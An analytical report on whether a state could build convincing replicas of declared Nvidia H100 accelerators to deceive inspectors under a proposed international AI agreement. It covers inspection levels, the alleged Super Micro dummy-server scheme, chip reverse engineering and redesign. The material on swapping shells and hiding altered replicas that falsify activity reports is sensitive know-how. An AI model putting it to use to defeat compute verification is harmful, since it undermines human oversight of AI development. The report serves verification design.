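# Could a State with Its Own Chip Factories Build Convincing Replicas of Declared AI Accelerators?

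## Declared chips, inspections and what counts as a convincing replica

AI accelerators are chips that carry out the arithmetic of neural networks, mostly multiplications and additions, many thousands at a time. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and its H100, announced in 2022, has become a common unit for measuring a company's or country's computing power. Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of accelerators working together for weeks or months, so several research groups have proposed that an international agreement to limit AI should rely on monitoring these chips. Each state would declare its accelerators, and inspectors would check that the declared chips exist, stay where they are and do only permitted work.

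No agreement in force requires states to report their AI accelerators and let inspectors check them. Under such an agreement, each reported accelerator would be a declared chip. A state could try to cheat by swapping a declared chip for a replica, a device made so that inspectors will take it for a declared chip of a given model. A smuggler can make a crude replica from a metal case and a sticker. A state with its own chip factories has more to work with, and might in principle produce one that computes. How far it could get depends on what an H100 physically consists of, what the state wants the replica for, and how closely the inspectors look.

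### Why an agreement would count chips

The fullest draft of such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt work on AI smarter than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training runs by FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations a run uses. The coalition would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

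Nobody can count arithmetic operations from outside a building, so the draft regulates them through the hardware. States would locate existing AI chips, track new ones as they leave the factory and monitor how their owners use them. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep a concentration of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025). Scher and colleagues think this is practical because the chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier work needs thousands of them.

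A few missing chips matter little compared with a thousand. NVIDIA (2022) gave the H100 a preliminary rating of about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number formats common in training. At that peak rate, sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while a thousand would need less than twelve days. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, so a month is a fairer guess for the thousand, which is still short. A state that could convince inspectors that a thousand chips were in a monitored hall, while using them elsewhere, would have defeated the draft's central limit.

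Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give several reasons to count chips even though data centres are much bigger. Improved methods of distributed training will let many small sites act as one large one, covert data centres may be hard to find, and the supply chain for AI chips is narrow enough to monitor. Their low-technology option requires no new inventions. Inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that declared chips do not leave. This method depends heavily on the first count, because if a replica is already in the rack when the inspectors arrive, the cameras will only show that the replica has stayed there.

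*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the inspector's job into verifying that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules and verifying that there are no undeclared uses, either in hidden facilities or in the unaccounted hours of known ones. Replicas can undermine both tasks. A replica installed in place of a genuine chip can free that chip for unmonitored work at a hidden site. A replica with abilities that the declared model lacks can also do unmonitored work itself, at a site that inspectors visit regularly.

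### What an H100 consists of

The die, at the centre, is the single piece of silicon that carries the circuits. According to Nvidia, it measures 814 square millimetres, a little less than three centimetres on a side if it were square, and holds 80 billion transistors, or close to 100 million per square millimetre. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it on 4N, a process it customised for Nvidia. A process, or process node, is a generation of manufacturing technology with its own dimensions and design rules.

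The H100 die is nearly as large as a die can be. Lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern onto the silicon, can expose only a limited area at once. According to a magazine article on Readly (2024), this reticle limit is around 858 square millimetres, and the H100 die measures 814. A factory copying the die with larger transistors would therefore have almost no room to enlarge it.

Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), each a pile of memory dies, sit around the die. The die and stacks rest on an interposer, a layer of very fine wiring that connects them inside a shared package. The package sits on a circuit board with its power supply and connectors, and the board goes into a server, often with seven others.

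"H100" covers more than one product, so any comparison must specify the version. NVIDIA describes one version on a board type called SXM5, with 80 gigabytes of HBM3 in five stacks, and another on a standard PCIe card with the older HBM2e. Both use the same die design, which has 144 streaming multiprocessors, the repeated blocks that do the arithmetic. The SXM5 version has 132 of them in use and the PCIe version 114. Chipmakers commonly sell dies with some blocks switched off, so that a defect in one block need not spoil the whole die. Because a genuine H100 contains these idle blocks, an inspector who found more blocks under a microscope than the data sheet lists could not conclude from that alone that the chip was a replica.

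The last component is invisible. These chips run firmware, low-level software that starts and controls the hardware. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a white paper from Nvidia, explains that the chip checks a digital signature at start-up and runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Each chip also has a key fused into it, which is the basis of its identity. A replica that copied every wire of the die would still lack an identity that Nvidia recognises.

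### Three kinds of replica and what each gains

The simplest replica is a shell, which looks like the original but computes nothing. A functional replica also runs the same programs as the original and returns the same results at about the same speed. An altered replica does all this but hides a difference, such as extra computing power or a monitoring function that gives false readings.

The functional replica is harder to make, but that extra difficulty does not bring the state a greater benefit, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a state has *N* genuine declared chips and secretly makes *R* replicas, each with a fraction *r* of a genuine chip's computing power. It can run the replicas at a hidden site and leave the declared chips in place, or it can put the replicas at the declared site and move *R* genuine chips to the hidden one.

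| | Power at the declared site | Power at the hidden site | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-ins stay hidden | *N* | *rR* | *N* + *rR* |
| Stand-ins swapped in | *N* − *R* + *rR* | *R* | *N* + *rR* |

Swapping moves (1 − *r*)*R* of computing power from the declared site to the hidden one, so the total is the same in both rows.

If a replica works as well as the original, *r* is 1 and the state gains no computing power by swapping. A state that can build a thousand working equivalents of the H100 already has that much secret computing power and can run the chips at a hidden site. Putting them in the inspected hall would expose them to inspection with no benefit. It would also force the state to copy Nvidia's design in every visible and measurable respect, whereas a chip for secret use could have any design that suited the state's own factories. Swapping doesn't get around controls on manufacture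 either, because the new dies have to escape the tracking of factory output wherever they are installed.

A state can gain more computing power by swapping slower replicas for genuine chips at a declared site than by hiding the replicas. If the replicas run at half the original's speed, swapping in a thousand of them frees a thousand genuine chips for secret use, while hiding them would supply the power of only five hundred. But a speed test at the declared site would reveal that the replicas are slower. The closer a functional replica comes to the original's speed, the less the state gains by swapping it in instead of hiding it.

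Shells are at the other extreme, with *r* equal to 0. A thousand shells free a thousand genuine chips, and the state can make shells without a chip factory. But the declared site loses the work of a thousand chips, and inspectors may notice. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Inspectors could rerun part of the declared work to check the register. A shell does no work, so the state would have to run its share on other machines or falsify its entries in the register. Shells are therefore most useful where nobody expects the chips to be running, such as in storage.

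The table does not cover altered replicas, because its *r* describes a power that the inspector can measure. If each of 10,000 chips at a monitored site had a fifth more capacity than its declared model, the site would hold the equivalent of 2,000 undeclared chips without needing a secret building or power line. The extra work would still draw electricity and give off heat, which could help inspectors detect it. Baker and colleagues propose sensors that record power use for much the same purpose.

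The hidden difference could also lie in what the chip reports. Baker and colleagues discuss a verification method in which AI chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis, and they list untrusted suppliers among its severe security challenges. An inspected state that makes the chips, or convincing replicas of them, is an untrusted supplier. Being able to hide an alteration inside a working replica justifies the replica's cost, and is the most serious reason for a state with factories to attempt one.

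### Five levels of inspection

Whether a replica is convincing depends on what checks the inspector performs on it. The levels below run roughly from the cheapest check to the most expensive.

| Inspection | What the inspector does | What a replica has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Counts servers and compares serial numbers with the declaration | Case, stickers and packaging |
| Opening the server | Takes off the cover and the cooler and looks at boards and packages | Visible parts, their markings, their size and weight |
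| Running tests | Powers the chip and runs programs of the inspector's choosing | Results, speed, memory and power draw |
| Attestation | Asks the chip for a signed statement about its identity and firmware | A secret key that the verifier accepts |
| Laboratory teardown | Removes a sampled chip, images its layers and compares them with a reference chip | The circuit itself and the materials it consists of |

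A reference chip is a chip known to be genuine, ideally one that the inspector bought or took from the factory without the inspected state's help. It has to be the same version as the declared chip because versions can differ, as they do between the H100's two boards.

A good shell might pass the first two checks. With the cooler off, an inspector can see the die and the memory stacks, so the shell would need plausible pieces of silicon in the right places, but these could be blank or come from scrap. It would fail the third check because it can't run a program. The step from the second level to the third is therefore the largest in the table, since a state can make a shell in a workshop but needs a semiconductor industry to make a chip that runs programs.

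Unlike the other checks, attestation tests whether a device holds a secret key, and it tests the hardware only indirectly. NVIDIA describes it as cryptographic proof that a GPU (its term for the chip) is genuine and runs authentic firmware. A perfect copy of the circuits would fail without an accepted key, while a much cruder device with a key taken from a genuine chip might pass if the inspector checked nothing else. Scher and Thiergart see the same weakness in proposals for chips that prove their own location, because anyone who extracts the private key can fake the answer. A device that passes at the fourth level may therefore still fail at the third, so an inspector would want to check both.

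Teardown is the check most likely to expose an altered replica, since by definition the replica behaves like the original in the tests the inspector thought to run. Delayering destroys the chip, so inspectors could do this only to a sample. They would also need something to compare the images with. Baker and colleagues list deciding whether a scanned chip layout matches its design files as an open research problem. Comparison with a reference chip is easier, where one exists, because the inspector can look for differences between two sets of images without understanding what every circuit does.

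The inspection levels also differ in what a state would have to consent to. Reading serial numbers reveals almost nothing sensitive. Running programs on a machine that holds a company's models, or taking a chip out of the country to cut it up, demands much more of the state, and negotiators may well settle for less than the engineers would like. If the agreement allows only the first two levels, a replica that would fail in a laboratory can still pass inspections for years.

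### The dummy servers in the Super Micro case

Evidence about the lowest level comes from a criminal export-control case that did not involve an AI agreement. On 19 March 2026, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment against three men associated with Super Micro Computer, a Californian maker of AI servers: its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw; a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang Chang; and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) alleges that they sold about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia and that this company was a front for buyers in China. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, lists the chips as Nvidia's B200, H100 and H200.

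The servers were supposed to be in the buyer's warehouses. According to the prosecutors, they had already gone to China, and the defendants had staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working physical replicas, in their place. The defendants allegedly used the dummies first for an audit by the manufacturer's compliance team in August 2025, then used some of them again for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce, which the summary of the indictment dates to December. Before that inspection, the prosecutors say, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and a broker unpacking dummies, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and putting the machines back into the manufacturer's boxes.

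Most of this remains alleged, and the prosecutors' release states that every fact in it should be treated as an allegation. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. His October plea, part of a deal with prosecutors, makes it hard to doubt that a diversion scheme existed, but it does not bind the other two defendants. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved to March 2027 (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Chang had not appeared in court by the time of Sun's plea, and the company is not a defendant (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

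The scale is also somewhat uncertain. *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a parallel release from the U.S. Department of Justice, quotes an FBI official as saying "hundreds of servers" were diverted, while the text below the quotation refers to thousands of dummies.

If the account is right, a handful of people without a chip factory equipped whole warehouses with shells they thought good enough to show to a government inspector. It is less clear whether the shells worked, because the release calls the second display an attempt to pass the inspection but does not give the result. The scheme also did not rely only on the quality of the shells. According to the indictment's summary, Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and managed access to the sites, and false leases were used to suggest that the buyer had enough data-centre space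 for its purchases.

It also helped that the servers were supposedly in storage, because an inspector wouldn't expect a boxed server to have a running fan or a network connection. The chips that matter most under an agreement on AI would be in racks, drawing power and producing results that somebody could check. Even in the warehouse, an inspector could have plugged in one machine chosen at random and found out what it was without a laboratory.

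## Recovering the design from a finished chip

A replica that computes needs a working circuit design. Nvidia keeps the H100's design secret, but every H100 contains a full physical copy of it. A state with thousands of these chips can spare a few to take apart and can work out the design from them, a process called reverse engineering. The state might also steal Nvidia's design files or have its own engineers design a different circuit that behaves the same way.

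### Cold War copies

Western export restrictions gave the Soviet Union and East Germany a reason to copy Western chips, and they did so for decades. CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025) quotes Chris Miller's *Chip War* on one of the earliest attempts. Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of Soviet microelectronics, put an early American integrated circuit under his microscope and ordered his engineers to copy it "one-for-one" within three months.

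Processors took longer. Engineers in Kiev began copying Intel's 8080 in August 1976, two years after its introduction, and completed the first prototypes in 1977–78, according to CPU Shack (2021). Zeptobars' *Reverse-engineering of KR580VM80A / i8080 is complete!* (2015) announced a full schematic of the Soviet chip. Its layout was similar to Intel's but not identical, so the chip was not the layer-by-layer copy it is reputed to be. The project found no instructions that differed.

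East Germany's U880, a copy of the Zilog Z80, went into production in 1980, four years after the original. Otto-von-Guericke Universität's *U880* (2022) calls it an optimised clone. It ran even the Z80's undocumented instructions and reproduced its bugs. However, *The Story of the Soviet Z80 Processor* (Yakovlev, 2021) describes an instruction that sets a status bit on Zilog's chip but not on the East German one. A program of a few lines could therefore distinguish the two, although almost any ordinary program would run on both.

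The Soviet version of the Z80 shows that claims of fast copying can be unreliable. An engineer from the institute responsible, whom Yakovlev quotes, wrote that the team produced a complete equivalent in nine months, after four iterations. But early chips with the Soviet name are marked "U880 / 5" on the die, and Yakovlev concludes that the silicon came from East Germany. The Angstrem factory near Moscow began using its own masks, the templates for printing a chip's layers, only towards the end of 1993, three years after the project began, even though it had a finished East German copy to work from.

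The most ambitious of these copies was East Germany's U80701, a 32-bit processor based on the MicroVAX 78032 from the American company Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Development ran from 1986 to 1990, and accounts describe the chip as an identical copy. *Was there Cyrillic text visible on Intel 386 chips after decapping?* (2019), a repost of a forum answer, relays a newspaper interview with an East German engineer who recalled colleagues taking Western components apart "micrometer by micrometer". He said this took as much effort as developing a new chip. His testimony is second-hand and was given decades later, but it fits the four years the project took.

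| Copy | Original | Time taken | Transistors | Transistors in an H100, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet K580IK80 | Intel 8080 | Begun in August 1976, prototypes in 1977–78 | 4,758 | 17 million |
| East German U880 | Zilog Z80 | In production four years after the original | About 8,500 | 9 million |
| East German U80701 | DEC MicroVAX 78032 | About four years | About 125,000 | 640,000 |

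The counts for the two East German chips are those of the originals. All three copies ran the original's software, but the circuits were simple enough for a patient person to trace by eye. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, far too many to trace that way, so copying one depends on how much of the work machines can do.

### From silicon to netlist

*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 peer-reviewed publications on hardware reverse engineering. It describes five stages between a finished chip and its netlist, which lists the circuit's components and the connections between them.

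To prepare samples, engineers remove the package with acid or by milling. They often cut straight through one chip, because the cross-section shows the thickness and material of every layer. Then they delayer other samples, taking off one layer at a time with chemicals, polishing or ion beams. The surface has to stay flat to roughly one part in a million throughout, because the finest wiring layers in a modern chip are only tens of nanometres thick, while the H100 die is nearly three centimetres across. If the polishing goes too deep at one edge, it destroys circuits before anyone has photographed them.

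A scanning electron microscope then images the exposed layer pixel by pixel by sweeping a beam of electrons over it. Each image covers a small part of the layer, so software has to stitch the images into a mosaic and then stack the mosaics of different layers, lining up the vertical connections (vias) with the wires above and below them.

An H100 would require far more images than chip imaging ordinarily does. *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that takes up to 1,000 images. If each image were 16,384 pixels square and each pixel 5 nanometres wide, one layer of an H100 would need about 120,000 images, not counting the overlap needed to stitch them together. A misalignment no wider than a wire could connect the wrong parts of the circuit.

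In the fourth stage, segmentation, software identifies which pixels belong to wires, vias and transistors. This is easier for digital chips because designers build much of their logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that recur throughout the die. Once the software has a reference picture of each cell, it can search for matches. Software now uses machine learning for much of this work, but a model trained on one chip often does badly on another, or on a different layer of the same chip. Karadağ and colleagues expect people to keep correcting the output by hand.

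The last stage, netlist extraction, traces the wires between cells and records the connections. Mistakes from every earlier stage appear in the netlist as missing connections, false connections or gates of the wrong type.

### The largest chips recovered in public

The chips whose designs have been completely recovered in public are tiny by modern standards. The Soviet 8080 copy is among the best documented, and Hackaday's *looking inside the kr580vm80a soviet i8080 clone* (2015) reports that one engineer spent more than 1,000 hours on its 4,758 transistors. At that rate, recovering the design of an H100 would take about eight million working years. Enthusiasts have also published a working simulation of the ARM1, a 1985 processor with about 25,000 transistors. For Intel's 386, which has 285,000 transistors, *Reverse engineering standard cell logic in the Intel 386 processor* (2024) explains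 how particular cells work but does not provide a netlist of the whole processor.

Researchers have studied newer manufacturing processes, but these are still well behind the one used for the H100. Most of the chip papers that Karadağ and colleagues reviewed deal with processes between 180 and 28 nanometres, which the industry introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four deal with FinFETs, the transistors used in the H100, whose channel stands up from the silicon like a fin. The papers also don't necessarily describe recovering a whole chip.

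The public record probably understates what governments can do. Equipment for preparing and imaging samples costs millions of dollars, which Karadağ and colleagues say concentrates practical use in national security and supply-chain work, where people have good reasons not to publish. Another 39 papers in their collection don't specify the process studied. A secret laboratory may well be ahead of the universities, but no public evidence indicates that one has recovered the design of a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

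Commercial teardowns can make circuit recovery look more advanced than it is. In 2026 the research company SemiAnalysis opened a laboratory in Oregon that had taken 18 months to build, and published an analysis of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* reports measurements from the analysis, including a spacing of 32.5 nanometres between the tightest wires and a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre. Such figures describe the manufacturing process but not the circuit. An analyst can obtain them from a cross-section and a few small regions, because the same wire spacings and cells recur across the die. Hepp and colleagues likewise separate technology analysis from circuit extraction. A laboratory can be excellent at technology analysis without having attempted circuit extraction on a large chip.

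### How long the imaging would take

Imaging the 814-square-millimetre die with pixels 5 nanometres wide would produce about 3.3 × 10^13 pixels per layer. One beam recording 10 million pixels a second would need about 38 days per layer, or about a year and a half for fifteen layers, a reasonable round number for a chip of this kind. Doubling the number of beams would halve the time.

At ten million pixels a second, a microscope has 100 nanoseconds for each pixel. Ordinary electron microscopes can scan that quickly, but the pictures are noisy, and operators who need clean ones often spend a microsecond or more per pixel. The German company Zeiss sells much faster microscopes with 61 or 91 parallel beams, and rates the 61-beam model at about 1.2 billion pixels a second.

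| Recording speed (pixels per second) | One layer | Fifteen layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million (one beam, clean images) | About a year | 15 years |
| 10 million (one beam, fast) | 38 days | A year and a half |
| 1.2 billion (61 beams, maker's rating) | 7.5 hours | 5 days |

The last row is optimistic because it leaves out the time for moving the sample, overlapping the tiles and repeating bad pictures. Multi-beam microscopes also usually collect secondary electrons, which show the shape of a surface well. But Karadağ and colleagues report a preference for backscattered electrons when imaging metal layers, because they separate metal from insulation more clearly.

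Pixel size matters even more. If the wires repeat every 32.5 nanometres, as in the Kirin 9030, each is about 16 nanometres wide and only three pixels across. Halving the pixel width would make segmentation easier but quadruple the time, so the fast single beam would need more than six years. The upper layers have much thicker wires and could be imaged with coarser pixels, which would partly offset the extra time.

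Still, twenty fast single-beam microscopes could divide the work, each imaging different layers from different samples, and finish the fifteen layers in about a month. At one byte per pixel, the images would take up half a petabyte, which would fit on a few dozen hard drives. The chips would also be a minor expense, since a hundred H100s for practice and repeats would cost about $3 million at the 2025 prices implied by Scher and colleagues. It would be simplest for a state to take them apart before declaring its stock, because afterwards it would have to explain where they had gone.

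IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body, set a comparable target in its RAVEN programme (Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics). It asked for a tool that could image every layer of one square centimetre of a 10-nanometre chip in less than 25 days. An H100 has about eight times that area, so one such tool would need a little under seven months. The target shows what speed a government thought worth funding, but it doesn't establish that any team reached it.

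X-rays can image a chip's layers without removing them. In 2017 researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland imaged part of an Intel processor in three dimensions at a resolution of about 15 nanometres, and in 2024 the institute reached about 4 nanometres on an AMD chip made with a 7-nanometre process. That is sharp enough to show the H100's wiring. But both experiments used a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces very bright X-rays, and the samples were pillars only micrometres across. Covering an H100 would take about eight million squares 10 micrometres wide. For now, X-rays are better suited to checking a doubtful spot than to recording a whole die.

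### Errors across 80 billion transistors

If imaging takes months and reading the images correctly takes years, faster microscopes don't help much. If the software misreads each transistor or its connections with probability *p*, independently of the others, the netlist recovered from a chip with *N* transistors will contain about *Np* errors. The chance that it has none is (1 − *p*)^*N*, or roughly e^(−*Np*).

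At one error per 100,000 transistors, the Soviet copy of the 8080 would have a 95 per cent chance of being perfect. The same error rate would leave 800,000 errors in an H100 netlist. An even chance of a perfect H100 netlist would require an error rate of about one per 115 billion transistors.

Real errors are not independent, which both helps and hurts the copier. The H100's 144 streaming multiprocessors have the same basic design, so software can compare 144 pictures of each part and accept what most of them show. This would remove most errors caused by dust or uneven polishing. It would not correct a mistake in the library of cells, because that mistake would be repeated everywhere the cell occurs. Parts that appear only once on the chip, such as much of the control logic, would also have to be checked against separate samples. Karadağ and colleagues report that perfect results require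 several samples of the same chip in any case.

Some of the remaining errors would be harmless, but the H100's spare blocks can't compensate for the others, because a design error would be repeated in all 144 multiprocessors. If the team misses an error in simulation, it may not find it until the first chips come back from the factory, and each correction then requires new masks and another manufacturing run. The four iterations in the Soviet account of the Z80 were for a chip with fewer than 10,000 transistors.

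### Why a netlist is not yet a design

Even a perfect netlist of an H100 would be hard to use. It would list billions of gates and their connections, but not which gates form a multiplier, which wires together carry a 16-bit number, or what any part is for. Researchers call such a netlist a "sea of gates".

Karadağ and colleagues divide making sense of a recovered netlist into four steps. Analysts partition the netlist into groups, identify what each group does, reconstruct the procedure that the groups carry out together, and interpret that procedure in its context. Most research deals with the first two steps. The last still depends on experts working by hand. Almost all the published algorithms assume a netlist without errors, but netlists recovered from real chips contain them.

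Making a functional replica doesn't, in principle, require understanding the design. A factory using the same manufacturing process could copy the layout shape by shape without anyone knowing what the shapes do, much as Shokin wanted. But if the process changes, the layout has to change too, and engineers must at least know which signals are time-critical. Some circuits, such as those that drive the memory and the high-speed links, also depend on exact dimensions and electrical properties that a list of gates doesn't include.

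An altered replica requires more understanding of the design than an exact copy does. To give the chip hidden capacity or make it report false readings, engineers must find the relevant circuits and predict how changing them will affect the rest of the chip. But they don't have to understand the whole chip. A team that wanted to alter one activity counter could concentrate on the circuits around it, so partial understanding may be enough to build the replica most useful to a cheating state.

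This is the part of the work that artificial intelligence is most likely to change. Researchers already use graph neural networks, which learn from the pattern of connections between gates, to label adders, multipliers and other blocks. They have also adapted Meta's image-segmentation model SAM to pictures of chips. Published accuracy figures deserve some caution, since Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key results of only seven of the 187 papers. In most of the failed attempts the test material was missing, so the failures don't show that the methods don't work.

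Progress here is likely to be faster than in sample preparation because software can check the results. If a model labels a group of gates as a 16-bit multiplier, a formal verification program can prove or disprove the label, and the model can try again. An AI system could test millions of labels this way without a person checking each one. Karadağ and colleagues describe the later steps as largely unexplored, but they completed their literature search in December 2025, so their description doesn't account for the AI models of 2026. Analysis still can't recover a connection that polishing removed from every sample.

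### Camouflaged circuits

Chip designers have long known that competitors take their products apart. DEC's engineers left a message in clumsy Russian on the CVAX processor, meant to read "VAX - when you care enough to steal the very best". Zilog set traps in the Z80 to hinder copying.

Federico Faggin, one of the Z80's designers, recalled in an interview reproduced by Yakovlev that Zilog built traps into the chip to mislead copiers. One manufacturing step changed how a transistor worked without leaving a visible trace, so Zilog could make a transistor that looked ordinary but was always on. Faggin's colleague Masatoshi Shima placed six of these traps. A copier who relied on images of the chip would see a gate with three inputs where the real one responded to only two, and the copied chip would fail. Shima heard from the Japanese company NEC that the traps had delayed a copier by about six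 months. The Soviet team discovered the trick by probing the circuit elements electrically, and once it understood the principle, it could look for the other traps.

Modern camouflage works in much the same way. *Covert gates* use transistors that are permanently on or off because of their doping, the small amounts of other elements that manufacturers add to silicon. Fan, Rushevich and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable IP Mimicry*, explain that these transistors look normal under a scanning electron microscope and that, to their knowledge, nobody has published a successful reverse engineering of covert gates. Their own method relies on covert gates, so they have an interest in the claim, and a state laboratory may be able to do more than published attacks show. But the principle is sound, because an image of a gate's shape doesn't reveal its doping.

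Newer methods disguise whole circuits. In *Disguising Topology and Side-Channel Information through Covert Gate- and ML-Enabled IP Camouflaging*, Fan, Koblah and Forte (2026) made one cipher's S-box, a small substitution table, resemble another's. They tested the disguise on a graph neural network trained to recognise circuits. When they disguised the cipher DES as AES, the network's F1 score, which runs from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (perfect identification), was about 0.9 for the false identity and no more than 0.015 for the true one. Disguising a simpler cipher, PRESENT, as DES worked less well, with scores below 0.4 for the false identity.

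These were small circuits, modelled with a library of cells for an old 90-nanometre process. The disguise added between 2 and 14 per cent to their area and between 2 and 25 per cent to their power use. Nvidia could not have disguised a whole H100 if that added 14 per cent to its area, because the reticle limit lets the die grow by only about 5 per cent. It could have protected a few sensitive blocks, such as those that handle keys, but there is no public information on whether it did.

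Camouflage would mostly delay a copying team that had a supply of working H100s. The team could simulate the recovered netlist, compare its behavior with that of a genuine chip and investigate any differences. Covert gates make each difference harder to trace, especially if the netlist already contains thousands of ordinary errors. Covert gates could also hide an alteration from an inspector who relies on pictures of a delayered chip.

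### Stolen design files

Stealing the design files would avoid most of these difficulties. Nvidia's engineers describe the chip's logic in a readable hardware language, which software then turns into gates. The company almost certainly also has the final layout and a large collection of tests, and TSMC needs the layout to make the masks. The readable description would be the most valuable to a state using a different factory, because its engineers could generate new gates and a new layout from it. The tests would help them find their mistakes. Stealing only the layout would let them skip the imaging and segmentation, but the layout fits only the manufacturing process for which Nvidia prepared it.

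According to a historical account quoted in *Was there Cyrillic text visible on Intel 386 chips after decapping?*, Eastern secret services procured Western high-tech products during the Cold War so that engineers could analyse and rebuild them. Design files would have spared the engineers much of that analysis.

In February 2022, a month before Nvidia announced the H100, a group calling itself Lapsus$ broke into the company's systems. Nvidia confirmed that the intruders had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information. The material that appeared online included source code for DLSS, Nvidia's software for improving game graphics, and two certificates for signing software, which criminals then used to make malware look like Nvidia's. Lapsus$ claimed to have about a terabyte of data and threatened to publish complete chip design files for recent graphics processors.

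Nvidia has not confirmed that the group had such files, and no complete H100 design has appeared in public. The breach is therefore weak evidence that any state has the design, but better evidence that a state could get it, because the H100's files must have existed by then and Lapsus$ was a loose group of criminals, some of them teenagers. A national intelligence service would be more patient and have no reason to advertise its success. Inspectors can measure a state's factories and count its chips, but they have no comparable way to find out whether it holds stolen design files.

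### A new design with the same behaviour

A state could also design its own circuit to do the same job as Nvidia's. Processor makers have done this many times. AMD's Am9080, which entered mass production in 1975, ran the same instructions as Intel's 8080. Jacobs explains in *AMD's Am9080 at 50* that AMD implemented the chip on its own manufacturing process and did not copy Intel's exactly. NEC's V20 of 1982 fitted the same socket as Intel's 8088 and ran its programs, but it had 63,000 transistors to the 8088's 29,000, so the two were easy to tell apart under a microscope.

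These companies had an advantage that engineers copying the H100 would lack. The 8080 and 8088 had few instructions, and Intel published them for programmers. Nvidia documents the H100's native instructions only sparsely. It publishes an intermediate language, which its own software translates into native instructions. To run Nvidia's unmodified software, a replica must also reproduce the undocumented behaviour, including how the chip starts up and reports errors. The engineers can observe a genuine H100 as often as they like, but they can't try every combination of inputs, and an inspector may happen on one they missed.

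AI may shorten the design work. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had simplified an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's accelerators. In 2023 researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a processor of about four million gates that their software had designed from examples of inputs and outputs. This is close to what someone copying a chip's behaviour would want, but at four transistors a gate, the processor had only about a five-thousandth as many transistors as an H100. Circuits derived from examples can also waste area, and an H100 replica has almost none to spare. In preliminary trials of one such method on cipher S-boxes, Fan and colleagues found that the circuits took up more than ten times the normal area.

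Even a very good redesign would fail a laboratory comparison with a reference chip, because its circuits would differ almost everywhere. It could be convincing only under an agreement whose inspectors run programs but never remove a chip for delayering. With stolen layout files, a state could in principle make a replica that passes both kinds of check, if it had a factory able to print the layout.

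## Manufacturing the die on a different process

Suppose a state has Nvidia's complete layout for the H100, stolen or recovered from finished chips. The layout is designed for TSMC's 4N process, so China's most advanced contract chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), could not print it. Engineers would have to lay out the circuit again for SMIC's process, and the new die would probably be too big for a lithography machine to print in a single exposure.

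### Why SMIC can't print TSMC's layout

A layout is a set of drawings, at least one for each layer of the chip, of shapes that are often only tens of nanometres wide. Every process has design rules for how narrow a shape can be, how close it can be to its neighbours and which direction it can run. Nvidia's drawings follow the rules for 4N. If SMIC made masks from them, many of the finest lines would merge or break.

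One reason is that deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres and can print much finer features in one exposure. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of EUV machines. heise's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* notes that TSMC has used EUV since at least its 5-nanometre generation, while export bans have always kept the machines out of China.

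SMIC therefore builds its finest features in several steps. In quadruple patterning, a DUV machine prints widely spaced lines, and the factory coats their sides with a thin film. It then etches away the original lines and leaves the film on both sides, so each line becomes two. Repeating this makes four. SemiAnalysis took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030, which SMIC makes on its N+3 process, and *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) infers that SMIC starts with lines 128 nanometres apart and ends with transistor fins 32 nanometres apart. The method produces long, evenly spaced parallel lines, which further steps cut to length. A layout drawn for EUV can contain shapes that don't fit such a grid.

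Enlarging the drawings wouldn't help, because the dimensions of two processes don't differ by a single factor. Even N+3 and TSMC's older N6 process, which pack transistors almost equally densely, have different wiring. The wires in the lowest layer are 19 per cent closer together on N+3 than on N6, and those in the second layer are 33 per cent closer. Spacing in the third layer is about the same on both, and in the fourth it is 10 per cent wider on N+3. A layout for N6 would not work on N+3 at any magnification, and 4N differs from N+3 even more than N6 does.

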